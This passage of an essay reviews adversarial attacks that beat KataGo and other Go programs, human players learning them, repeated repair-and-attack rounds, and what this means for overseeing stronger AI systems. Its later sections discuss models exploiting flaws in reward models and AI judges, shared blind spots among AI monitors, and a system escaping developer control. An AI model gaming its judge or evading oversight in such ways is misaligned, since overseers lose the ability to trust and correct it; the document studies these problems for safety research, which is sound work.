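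Ratings work well for most Go players because someone who beats strong opponents nearly always beats weak ones too. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, so there should be few loops involving a player as strong as KataGo. The adversary is a clear exception, but someone had to build it by training a program for about a million games against one opponent. It doesn't show that such loops are common among players who are trying to play Go well.

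To predict the results among all three players, we need their win rates against each other, or at least a second rating for how well each defends a ring. KataGo would have a very high rating for ordinary play and a very low one for defending rings. A novice would be rated low for ordinary play but higher than KataGo for defending rings.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

If one rating can't describe KataGo, the meaning of "superhuman" is less clear. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued in February 2023 that the word no longer fits any Go program, because strong human players can beat the best of them.

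The post's title originally described Go as "unsolved". The writer changed it after several readers objected that a game is solved only when mathematicians know the result of perfect play, which nobody has ever known for Go on a full-sized board. Another reader doubted that the claim applied to Go programs in general, since the adversary rarely beat Leela Zero, but withdrew the objection after Tony Wang explained that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had the same weakness.

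A more substantial objection, already raised about Pelrine's games, was that people were carrying out a strategy found by an expensive training run. Without that strategy, no human comes close to beating these programs, so on this view it is misleading to say that humans have caught up.

The writer replied that chess and Go players routinely prepare with computers. If a friend or an opening book supplied the winning idea, nobody would say that the friend or the book had won the game. A player wins by knowing something the opponent doesn't, wherever that knowledge came from. The writer added that nobody can memorize a reply to everything a program might do, so the player has to learn an idea from the computer that they can apply to new positions, as they would from a human coach.

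This reply is convincing about who won Pelrine's games. The amount of computation the search took bears on how likely people were to find the weakness by themselves, but not on whether KataGo has it, since the weakness was in the 2022 network before anyone trained an adversary. But the comparison with preparing for a human opponent has a limit, which the writer accepted. A 6 dan amateur could exploit KataGo's weakness, while the writer expected that only another top grandmaster could exploit the flaws a computer could surely find in Magnus Carlsen's chess.

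Both sides agreed on nearly all the facts. One critic called the research great and said the complaint was only about terminology. Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends mainly on how the word is defined.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

The usual definition of "superhuman" concerns ordinary play. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, lists AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player in May 2017 under "superhuman level" in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. KataGo easily meets this standard despite Pelrine's wins.

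However, an average win rate depends on which opponents it includes. Suppose that some of KataGo's human opponents use the cyclic strategy and win 93% of their games, as Pelrine did on KGS, while the rest never win. If one opponent in a hundred uses the strategy, KataGo still wins about 99% of its games. It wins fewer than half only if more than 54% of its opponents use the strategy. The first case is more realistic when people use KataGo to practise and to review their games, but the second might be more realistic in a tournament with prize money, where everyone had time to prepare.

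The LessWrong post uses a stricter standard, under which a program is superhuman only if people can't beat it consistently. An occasional loss is acceptable, since the writer agrees that AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended the era of human dominance even though Lee won one game. The 2022 version of KataGo fails this test. But its weights didn't change between its release and the day Pelrine learned to beat it, so either it stopped being superhuman because people had learned something, or it never was superhuman and nobody knew. Under the second reading, we could never be sure that any program is superhuman, which may be why the title includes the word "probably".

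Some of the people closest to the programs have since qualified the word "superhuman". Gleave told Scientific American in 2024 that he had "definitely wrestled with" the question and that his team now says "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

That seems right, but "worst case" also needs a definition. Game theorists measure a player's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than against perfect play. If the komi rules out draws, two perfect players who swap colours would each win half their games. The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability is at least about 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50.

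People do no better by this measure. Based on the rating estimates, KataGo at 4,096 visits would win about 99.8% of ordinary games against the best human, so that player's exploitability is also nearly 50 points. All Go players, human or machine, are close to the maximum because perfect play is out of reach. If KataGo is worse than people in some respect, the difference must be in the kind of mistake it makes and how weak an opponent can be and still exploit it.

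### Blunders that a human would avoid

Tseng and colleagues propose a definition that compares individual decisions. In it, an observer who knows everything about a game can ask a human to take over some of the program's moves, which the human chooses without hindsight. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if there is no point at which a human of ordinary skill would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result by taking over.

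Each condition excludes something:

- The observer chooses when the human takes over. If the human had to choose, they would need to foresee the program's mistakes or be a better player overall.
- "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, since a coin toss sometimes finds the right move too.
- "Intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which can happen to spoil an attack, but they stop doing it as they improve.
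- "Substantially better" means, in Go, a win instead of a loss. A stricter version would also count any improvement of more than about five points.
- "Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, and researchers can set it at the level of an amateur, a professional or a world champion.

The definition also has to limit which opponents count, because some hypothetical opponents would make it impossible to satisfy. For example, an opponent far stronger than the program might resign whenever it detected a human, so any human would do better against it than the program, however well the program played. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing power and query access to the program.

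KataGo clearly fails the standard. In the game that Pelrine analysed for FAR AI, the adversary made the capture of KataGo's ring unavoidable at move 189. Just before that, the observer could let an amateur play KataGo's next move and save the ring. KataGo would then take over again and win by a huge margin. Often the defence is even simpler, because the human can just capture the adversary's group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot be saved. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can make the right decisions against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time", and that none of the programs in their experiments meets even the weakest version of the standard.

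They don't report a trial with a group of amateurs, so that percentage is a judgement by people who know the game well. Players of around 17 kyu lost to Adversary 0 about half the time, which is some reason for caution. Some of them may have lost their own rings, although people at that level lose groups in many ways. A proper trial would also need to hide which positions matter, because Go players solve a problem more easily when they know there is something to find, and asking them to take over a game is a strong hint. Researchers could mix the critical positions with ordinary ones and check how often amateurs defend the ring without being told it is in danger.

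Strong humans would sometimes fail this standard too. A professional who is short of time may overlook a capture that any club player would see. But an opponent can't normally cause this mistake, and the professional is unlikely to repeat it in the next game. The adversary got KataGo to make the same kind of mistake in nearly every game they played.

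## Games against programs changed to resist the strategy

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on rings in danger to stop it from repeating this mistake. The repaired networks beat the original adversary, but the researchers retrained the adversary and it won again. Pelrine also won again, though one of his wins took more than 20 attempts.

### Training on ring positions

Wu hand-built positions in which an attacker was partway through the cyclic strategy, and KataGo began a few of its self-play games from them. When the side with the ring neglected the ring and lost, the value network trained on that loss, so its estimates of that side's chances in similar positions gradually fell. The policy network learned the defence whenever the search found it in time.

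These games were still a small share of the total after the increase from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues imply that Wu was less willing than they were to give up ordinary playing strength for a better defence.

The training worked against the original adversary. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against it. The 2022 network, also playing without search, had lost every game. By December 2023, after a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary.

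KataGo learned the defence slowly, however. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, while a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. Once novices understand that a surrounded ring can run out of liberties like any other group, they can apply this to rings of any shape, whereas KataGo seems to have learned mainly about rings like the ones in its training.

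Wu gave a reason for this in comments under *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the later research. Fights around a ring vary in many ways. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group may have many liberties or few. There may also be kos, or another ring inside the first. Eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 combinations. Ordinary self-play covers the usual races between groups reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from those races doesn't carry over well enough to fights around rings. Wu expects an adversary to find one or two of the many remaining flaws, more or less by chance, and then keep exploiting them.

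### How retrained adversaries won again

The researchers continued training the original adversary, now against the May 2023 network. The adversary moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side and won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 7% to 33%.

They did the same with two later networks, each time starting from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network:

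| KataGo network | Further training for the adversary | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

These win rates are lower than the original adversary's 97% against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, so the repair made KataGo harder to beat. But KataGo did not become steadily harder to beat as the repair went on. The last network had received 4.7 times as much of the new training as the first, yet the adversary needed the least retraining to beat it and beat it most often.

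Luck may explain part of that. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary for the December 2023 network happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. The adversary they later trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained for that network. So the results partly reflect how well each adversary's training went.

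Between the last two rows of the table, Wu repaired KataGo again. After the researchers told him about the new attacks, he added positions from them to its training in February 2024. This time the effect came much faster. By May, the adversary that had won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits won only 3%. Another adversary, which used a trick without rings, had won 91% at 512 visits and now lost all 200 games. Training on an attack protected KataGo well against that attack, but the team could still find a new ring attack that worked.

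Pelrine studied the records of all three new attacks and tried each himself, again without computer help during the games. He always played against the December 2023 network, even when he copied the adversary trained against its successor. Using one opponent makes his results easier to compare with one another but harder to compare with the adversaries'.

### The gift attack

The researchers found the trick without rings by training an adversary from an early version of the original, which had not yet learned to build rings, in the hope that it would learn something new. KataGo would needlessly give this adversary two stones, and a dead group would come back to life.

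An invented position in the corner of the board shows how this works. KataGo has a stone on B1, and A1 and C1 are empty. The attacker has stones on A2 and B2, part of a group with one eye elsewhere, while KataGo holds C2 and D1. The attacker's group is dead because it can't force a second eye in the corner. Play then goes as follows:

1. KataGo plays A1. Its stones on A1 and B1 now form a pair whose only liberty is C1.
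2. The attacker plays C1 and captures both.
3. KataGo wants to play B1, which would capture the stone on C1. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, and positional superko forbids that. KataGo has to play elsewhere.
4. The attacker plays B1, which makes A1 an eye. The group has two eyes and can no longer die.

KataGo could have avoided this by leaving the corner alone. It gains nothing from the gift even without a superko rule, since it gives up two stones, takes back one and ends up with the same position. Tseng and colleagues find the mistake especially strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids.

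Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. He guesses that the network has overgeneralized from similar shapes, which are common in ordinary games but harmless there because the moves come in a different order. The type of superko rule affects the best move in far fewer than one position in a thousand, so training probably did little to teach the network the exception.

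Pelrine used the gift attack to beat the December 2023 network on 10 March 2024. He played White, and KataGo played without search, well below the 64 visits at which this network is slightly stronger than the best human. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes the game. Pelrine took the left and bottom of the board. From move 70 he prepared a place where KataGo might offer a gift, and from move 154 he prepared a second.

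On move 177 KataGo offered two stones, and Pelrine declined to capture them. If he had captured them, KataGo could have threatened four of his stones on move 179, and he would have had to answer. That exchange would have added two stones to the board, making it legal for KataGo to recapture because the position would no longer have been a repetition. So the attacker must set up the right shape and also leave the program few threats anywhere on the board.

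He prepared a third place from move 186 to improve his chances. On move 193 KataGo gave away two stones and revived one of his dead groups. On move 215 it revived the largest one in the same way, and it resigned soon afterwards. In some earlier attempts KataGo had given him stones but still won on points, much as JBXKata005 did in the game it won on KGS.

A strong player could set up the shape fairly easily, but the attack stopped working when KataGo used search. Pelrine tried it several times at 256 and 512 visits, preparing the right shapes and keeping the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never made the gift.

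One reason is that the gift attack does its damage soon after the program's mistake. Wu describes the flaw as a blind spot of two or three moves, which even a modest search can overcome. With a ring, the attacker can make the capture certain many moves before it happens, too far ahead for the search to reach. Nobody has found a way to lengthen the gift attack like that.

The attacker also needs other moves on the board to be valuable enough to divide KataGo's search, but not so valuable that KataGo plays them instead of making the gift. Without such moves, the search follows the line where the attacker takes the stones at once and finds the danger. The range that works narrows as the number of visits grows. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, while Pelrine had to judge the balance by eye. The adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell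 sharply above 1,024.

### The revised ring

The second attack that Pelrine learned was another version of the cyclic strategy. The adversary built almost the same shape inside every ring, with a pattern of cut stones that FAR AI calls a double cut. Training had probably taught KataGo to beat many of the easier versions, so the adversary had to repeat a narrow one precisely.

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with this attack at 512 visits. He won on 19 May 2024, playing Black. The preparation took most of the game:

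- Moves 3 to 18 drew KataGo's stones to the sides of the board, and by move 47 the ring had an outline.
- Moves 59 to 108 led KataGo to make an eye for the ring.
- By move 232 the ring was almost closed, and by move 249 Pelrine had surrounded it.
- He then played moves elsewhere until KataGo attacked the stones inside. That let him complete the double cut on move 266.

Pelrine had got this far in many of his failed attempts, but KataGo had then defended the ring in time. In this game he added an idea of his own. On move 277 he threatened to cut off a tail of KataGo's stones extending from the ring, and the same move filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo would have lost the whole ring by connecting the tail, so it played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail on move 279.

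On move 280, KataGo could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside it. It would then have kept a considerable lead, even without the tail. Instead, it played elsewhere again. Pelrine filled another liberty on move 281, and the ring was lost.

He thinks the last threat worked because it looked like an ordinary, valuable capture, a move Black would have wanted to play even if the ring had been safe. The search may have concentrated on the tail as a result. One successful game can't confirm this, but KataGo made the same critical mistake when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits, so the trap probably doesn't depend on limiting the search to 512 visits.

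The adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat, yet it won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it may exploit small errors that it can detect only with access to KataGo's network, or that its plan may contain another element that nobody has identified. In either case, Pelrine had learned what the attack looked like but not everything that made it work, and he compensated with the double threat, which suits a human player.

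### The larger ring

The adversary trained against the May 2024 network builds a bigger, longer ring and gives its surrounding stones plenty of liberties, so KataGo has to detect the threat earlier. Pelrine copied this strategy against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, eight times the search he had faced in May, and won on his third attempt on 4 July 2024.

He wanted the ring to be large and to have an eye, and he wanted his own groups around it to have many liberties. The adversary's games showed that the eye was unnecessary, but it had helped in some earlier attacks. It was difficult to get the size of the group inside the ring right. If the group was too small, the ring would be small as well, and if it was too big, KataGo might invade it or the ring might connect to KataGo's other stones.

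Pelrine played Black and started the strategy on move 3. By move 106 KataGo had outlined a large ring. Pelrine began to surround it from above on move 109 and from the right on move 141. KataGo then used move 142 to make an eye for the ring, although it could have taken points elsewhere or led the ring out to safety in several places. This was odd, and may mean that its search had found some danger. KataGo threatened to break out with moves 172 and 180, but Pelrine had closed the wall by move 191.

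KataGo's last chance came on move 232, when it could have attacked Pelrine's group in the top left and forced the standoff called seki. The ring would then have been in no immediate danger, and KataGo would have had enough time to capture another of the surrounding groups. It did not attack, and Pelrine filled another liberty and captured the ring on move 253.

| Attack | Machine's win rate | Pelrine's best result, always against the December 2023 network |
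|---|---|---|
| Gift | 91% against the December 2023 network at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit; several attempts at 256 and 512 failed |
| Revised ring | 65% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | Won at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts |
| Larger ring | 75% against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | Won at 4,096 visits on the third attempt |

Each human result in the table is a single win, so none gives a useful win rate. Chance or practice could also explain the difference between the two ring attacks. If every attempt had the same chance of success with either attack, and Pelrine failed 22 times in all before winning once with each, he would still have won with the larger ring after two failures or fewer about 13% of the time. He had also practised for months by the time he tried it. However, the larger ring worked against a deeper search,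 and Pelrine found it much easier to learn.

His explanation is plausible. A player can see whether a ring is big, count the liberties of the groups around it, and keep working towards both goals when the program makes an unexpected move. The double cut, however, requires an exact arrangement of stones, and the gift requires a balance that nobody can see on the board.

No human has published a win against the May 2024 network. The larger-ring adversary beat both that network and the December one, so a person who can beat one with this attack might well beat the other, but Pelrine's game doesn't prove it. In 2023 he won at 100,000 visits against a network without effective ring training, but his best result against a repaired network is at 4,096 visits. He may have been able to win at more visits, since he stopped after his third attempt.

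### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu repaired KataGo each time someone found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic method, iterated adversarial training. They trained the 2022 network until it could beat the original adversary, then retrained the adversary until it could beat the new network, and repeated the cycle for nine rounds. During the defensive part of each round, 18% of the network's games were against the latest adversary, a far larger share than Wu had used, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

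The network quickly learned to defend against each adversary it trained on, soon winning more than 95% of their games at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. Its ordinary play weakened only slightly, by an estimated 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits. But a ninth adversary was trained against the final network, which did not train against it in turn. This adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

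All nine adversaries used rings. The group inside was large in some rounds and tiny in others, and it sometimes contained kos. The last adversary preferred a small diamond of four stones. A person who can defend against one of these rings can almost certainly defend against all of them, so the network had evidently learned nine separate defences rather than the idea common to all of them.

The researchers also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds, and they describe the games in *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on FAR AI's site. One adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture and gets the program to fill its own last liberties. The other passes on its first few turns, for reasons nobody understands. They won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. A strong attack still existed after the nine rounds,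 but it was harder to find.

Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training the defences took 282. Once an attack is known, training a program to defend against it therefore takes relatively little computation. A program could in principle train on a much larger collection of attacks, but finding them first would take much more computation.

There is no record of a human game against the final network. Tseng and colleagues list Pelrine's wins with the gift, the revised ring and the larger ring, and a win against a program with a different type of network, but none of his listed games is against a network from the nine rounds.

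### A program without convolution

Tseng and colleagues built their transformer program to test Wu's idea that convolution makes KataGo misjudge rings. Its network divides the board into squares of two by two points, and in every layer each square can use information from any other square. They trained it from scratch through self-play, so it didn't inherit KataGo's mistakes.

The program played three games against professionals and one published game against Pelrine, each with 65,536 visits per move divided among 64 parallel threads.

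| Opponent | Rank | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yilun Yang | 7 dan professional | Program won by 12 points | 287 moves |
| Ryan Li, first game | 4 dan professional | Li won by resignation | 209 moves |
| Ryan Li, second game | 4 dan professional | Program won by 4 points | 255 moves |
| Kellin Pelrine, cyclic attack | 6 dan amateur | Pelrine won by resignation | 244 moves |

Yang had 90 minutes and Li only five, though both got extra time in 30-second periods. Li played the second game without the Flying Dagger and led at times, but lost the lead through small mistakes. Three games are too few to measure the program's strength, but they fit the estimate that it plays at about the level of a top professional.

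Pelrine's game followed the usual plan. According to FAR AI, he had set up a loose square of white stones by move 56 as the group inside the ring. He then slowly surrounded the ring and gave his outer groups many liberties. From about move 176 he filled the ring's liberties and pushed the program to make the last connections that closed the ring. After move 208 the program could no longer save it. Tseng and colleagues call this the easiest of his later attacks to carry out, but they don't say how many attempts he made.

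The researchers also retrained the original adversary against the transformer program. The retrained adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, this time with the program running on a single thread, which makes it slightly stronger. Even before retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. This small share is notable because the adversary loses to novices and had not previously played the transformer or any program trained on the transformer's games.

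These results show that the weakness can arise without convolution. KataGo's network could still fail for the reason Wu gave, while the transformer fails for another. The researchers also trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformer, and it became vulnerable at a lower playing strength. Transformers may therefore be slightly more resistant, though both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger.

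The transformer may also have been vulnerable because it had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might be able to follow a ring all the way round. To test this, the researchers built a ring by hand on an 11 by 11 board, where there is less to follow. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate dropped to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits the program also evaluated the unbroken ring correctly. The error on such a small board makes lack of depth a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

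The transformer and KataGo both learned through self-play, in which a program that judges rings incorrectly may lose few games as a result. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely remaining cause, although they have not tested a strong program trained in any other way.

### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. In May 2024 it began releasing larger convolutional networks, which the team didn't attack because that would have meant updating their own software. In October 2025 it gained an experimental setting for reviewing games. If a user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had missed, KataGo can use that result when the user steps back to an earlier position. The setting may help someone who suspects that a ring is in danger, but it is off by default and doesn't correct the network.

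The notes for KataGo's May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training transformers. By August KataGo had released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the website now uses the strongest of them, and that this network misreads complicated fights less often. AI Sensei is describing its own product, and it gives no results for rings.

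*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents ResTNet, a program separate from KataGo that combines convolutional and transformer blocks and is meant partly to read circular groups correctly. Tseng and colleagues report that in a test on prepared ring positions, ResTNet did better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

No one appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against the cyclic strategy or the gift attack, whether played by a person or a machine. The release notes from July 2024 to May 2026 mention none, and Wu's comments on the attacks concern the 2024 results. Shin Jin-seo, a leading Korean professional, reportedly won two of three games against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, but nothing suggests that he used either attack.

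The new networks may still be vulnerable even though they use transformers, since the earlier transformer program lost to the same strategy. They are probably much stronger than that program, and if Wu has kept the ring positions in KataGo's training, they have been trained on positions that the earlier program never was. Retraining an adversary against the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, which a research group could afford to repeat. A human test would cost even less. Pelrine, or another strong amateur who knows the larger-ring attack, could play 20 games against the current network at each of 512, 4,096 and 65,536 visits and publish all of them, including the losses.

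## What the games imply about weak overseers of strong systems

Pelrine would lose nearly every ordinary game against the repaired network he beat in 2024. Anyone who oversees an advanced AI system may face the same imbalance, because they have to judge or correct the system's work even when it is more capable than they are. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), oversight still ultimately depends on human judgement, and people are fast becoming its weak link as AI systems produce longer and more complex work. The Go games offer some hope, but the team that found KataGo's flaw had advantages that an overseer may lack.

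### The argument in steps

1. Pelrine could not match KataGo in ordinary play.
2. The adversary was a far weaker Go player than Pelrine. It ranked around 17 kyu and lost to a novice.
3. The adversary found a way to beat KataGo, and Pelrine worked out the plan from its games. He then used it against programs the adversary had never trained against.
4. KataGo did not detect its own mistake. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% until just before it lost the ring.

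Finding a flaw in a system doesn't require more general skill than the system has. One clear example is enough to establish this, but not how often a weaker party would succeed.

"Weaker" here means weaker at Go. Eleven researchers worked on the project, with a computing cluster. Part of the skill behind the attack came from KataGo itself, because the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

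Adam Gleave recalled in 2023 that many people had told him beforehand that searching for a weakness in the Go programs was a waste of time. About half thought he was extremely unlikely to find one, and the other half thought that weaknesses obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating one. The result refutes the first group. The second group was right that weaknesses existed, but knowing that a flaw exists somewhere doesn't help an overseer much until someone finds it.

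Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far better than any human, and Go is a contest against an opponent, so training should have exposed many of KataGo's weaknesses. They infer that many other systems are probably vulnerable too, but concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. We can't tell which is true from Go alone.

### What made the search possible

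The team's success depended on seven conditions. Some of them also hold for someone who oversees a language model or an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks, often with software tools).

| Condition | In the Go games | When overseeing a language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy | Anyone could download KataGo's 2022 network | The developer has one, but outsiders often use a hosted version that can change |
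| Query access | Any position, as often as needed | The developer has this and the weights too, while outsiders may face limits |
| Large compute | 14% of KataGo's training compute for the cyclic adversary | Probably only the developer or another very large organisation |
| Very many trials | About a million games | Feasible for short answers, expensive for long tasks |
| A certain verdict | The rules score every finished game | Available for formal proofs and some code, but not for most advice or research |
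| A flaw simple enough to teach | A plan with four steps | Unknown until someone finds the flaw |
| No adaptation during play | KataGo's network stayed the same | The weights usually stay the same, but the model can react to what it reads and an agent can keep notes |

A developer has better access to its own model than the Go team had to the program it attacked. An outside auditor may have worse access, but could search for an attack on a similar model that is free to download, then try it on the model being audited, much as Pelrine did on KGS.

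It is hard to predict how much compute finding a flaw will take. Training the passing adversary took 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. Training the cyclic adversary took about 100 times as much, and the team nearly cancelled that run before it succeeded. An overseer who stops a search after spending 5% of the system's training compute can't tell whether there is no flaw or whether one would have turned up at 10%.

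Playing a million Go games is practical because programs can play them in parallel and a lost game harms nobody. If an agent needed an hour for each trial, a million trials would keep 1,000 copies busy for about six weeks, in a simulation where their mistakes do no damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work flexibly, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. It also argues that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs too much for most organisations that deploy agents.

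Go's certain verdict on who won is probably the hardest condition to replace. The adversary learned a plan that looked terrible for most of the game, which was possible only because the rules scored the final result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks without such a verdict, AI systems that learn from human supervision will tend to make errors that people don't spot, and that some of these errors won't resemble the human mistakes reviewers know to look for.

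When serious flaws are rare, even a fairly accurate judge is a poor way to find them. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and a judge is right 95% of the time about both good and bad outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 that are flawed and 4,995 that are fine. Fewer than 2% of the flagged outputs would be flawed, so a search rewarded for getting outputs flagged would mostly find good ones that the judge mistakes for bad.

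A verdict can also be certain without measuring what people care about. Some Go players dismissed the passing attack because it worked only under automatic scoring. Similarly, an agent's code can pass every automatic test without doing what the user wanted.

People's ability to learn the flaw matters more when they have to recognise it without the program that found it, or in a system they can't query. The team was partly lucky that a person could learn the flaw it used. Pelrine learned the larger ring quickly but never got the gift attack to work against a program that used search, so even in Go some of the flaws that a machine found were of little use to a person.

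### A system that does not hold still

In the 2023 LessWrong discussion of the results, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that they were bad news for safety. A well-behaved model that its developer releases or sells stays the same for long periods, he reasoned, so an attacker can search it for a flaw that is hard to find but easy to use, and may need to succeed only once. A harmful system that kept improving itself would regularly train larger successors, and old exploits would mostly fail against them. Its opponents would also have no copy on which to run a slow search. Branwen concluded that such searches favour attackers over defenders.

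One commenter replied that people could have found the ring without a machine. The commenter thought the idea would probably be among the first 1,000 that a group of players came up with. If testing each idea took a player a week, 100 good players could test them all in ten weeks. Branwen doubted this and compared the adversary to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and often exposes faults that human reviewers have missed for decades. He also thought the point made little difference to safety, because someone defending a model has to find every flaw and someone fighting a hostile system would get a copy of it too late.

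The later Go results partly support him. The original adversary stopped winning once KataGo had trained against it, and the team needed a copy of each new network to find the next attack. Finding an attack can also take too long. Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about three weeks on 100 GPUs, so if the system changed every week, the attack would be three versions out of date by the time it was ready.

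But a new version doesn't always remove an old flaw. KataGo trained on ring positions for more than a year, and a modified form of the ring still worked against it. Retraining the adversary against the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU-days, or about three days on 100 GPUs. Pelrine also beat programs that the team had never searched for flaws. An overseer who has studied earlier or related versions may therefore know where to look in a new one.

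The objection applies most strongly to a system that has already escaped its developer's control. Before then, the developer has a copy of every version it trains and can search each one for weaknesses before release. Overseers have access to these frozen copies only for a limited time, so they have to search them then.

### When the judge has the flaw

The same games led Gleave and colleagues to the opposite worry. Many plans for making AI systems safe use one system to judge another. A common example is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score a second model's outputs. Training adjusts the second model to get higher scores. If the reward model has a flaw, the second model can get a high score by exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task well.

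In this arrangement, the judge takes KataGo's place and the model in training takes the adversary's. The judge stays the same for long stretches, answers millions of queries and gives a definite score each time, so nearly all the conditions in the table are met, but they favour the model being supervised. Nobody has to intend an attack, because ordinary training rewards whatever raises the score. The flaw also doesn't have to be simple enough to teach, since no person has to use it.

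Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the LessWrong discussion that this problem mainly means developers need more human ratings than they would with a better judge, but the process still works. He argued that developers keep collecting human ratings on the new model's outputs, and those ratings correct the judge wherever the model has learned to exploit its flaws. Greenblatt thought a similar argument would apply to debate and other methods in which AI systems help people to judge.

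Gleave largely agreed about ordinary reward models. At worst, he thought, the model would keep switching between ways of fooling the judge, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. But he suspected that the number of human ratings needed might grow exponentially as tasks get harder, whereas with a reliable judge it would grow only in proportion. The correction also relies on a person who isn't fooled, and he saw no such safeguard for work too complex for people to assess. He suggested that a judge might learn to answer "I don't know" to suspicious inputs and leave them to a slower method, but recognising those inputs is an unsolved problem.

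The repairs to KataGo followed a similar cycle. After nine rounds, the latest adversary still won most of its games at 4,096 visits, so the cycle converges slowly, if at all. In Go, every loss is clear from the rules, and an amateur can see what went wrong. Gleave's harder case has neither advantage, so the Go results probably understate its difficulty.

A second AI judge may not help if it has the same flaw. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) warns that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. In Go, separate groups built KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but all three programs misjudge rings. Someone who asked Leela Zero to check whether KataGo's ring was safe would probably have got the same wrong answer.

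### Beating a system and supervising it

Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits shows that finding an exploit in a system does little to help someone judge the rest of its work. KataGo played 105 moves before resigning. Pelrine could be sure it should have defended the ring at some point, but he could not have marked the other moves right or wrong. If a 6 dan player disagrees with KataGo about an ordinary opening move, KataGo is almost certainly right.

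An overseer's job is usually more like judging those other moves, because it has to approve or reject individual pieces of work, most of which have nothing to do with any known flaw. An overseer who knows about rings has reason to distrust KataGo when a large ring is on the board, but that knowledge doesn't help it judge an invasion or an endgame, or catch a flaw that nobody has found yet.

Repairing a flaw doesn't change this, since every repair to KataGo left other flaws. More encouragingly, FAR AI found that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. A program that retrained after each loss might therefore lose to a given trick only a few times, whereas JBXKata005 lost to the same trick in 14 of 15 games. That would be good enough where a first failure does little harm, but not where it could do permanent damage.

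An exploit can still show that a system is not ready for a task where other people have a reason to attack it, and it gives developers a test that later versions must pass. In slides for a 2023 machine-learning conference, Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues recommend using adversarial search to improve or validate the robustness of safety-critical systems. Such a search is much better at proving that a system has a flaw than at validating its robustness, because it can miss flaws.

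### Checks that need no correct answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried to find errors in individual decisions without a certain verdict. They look for questions whose correct answers must fit together, even if nobody knows those answers. If a forecasting model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In general, for a model *f* and inputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, a check requires

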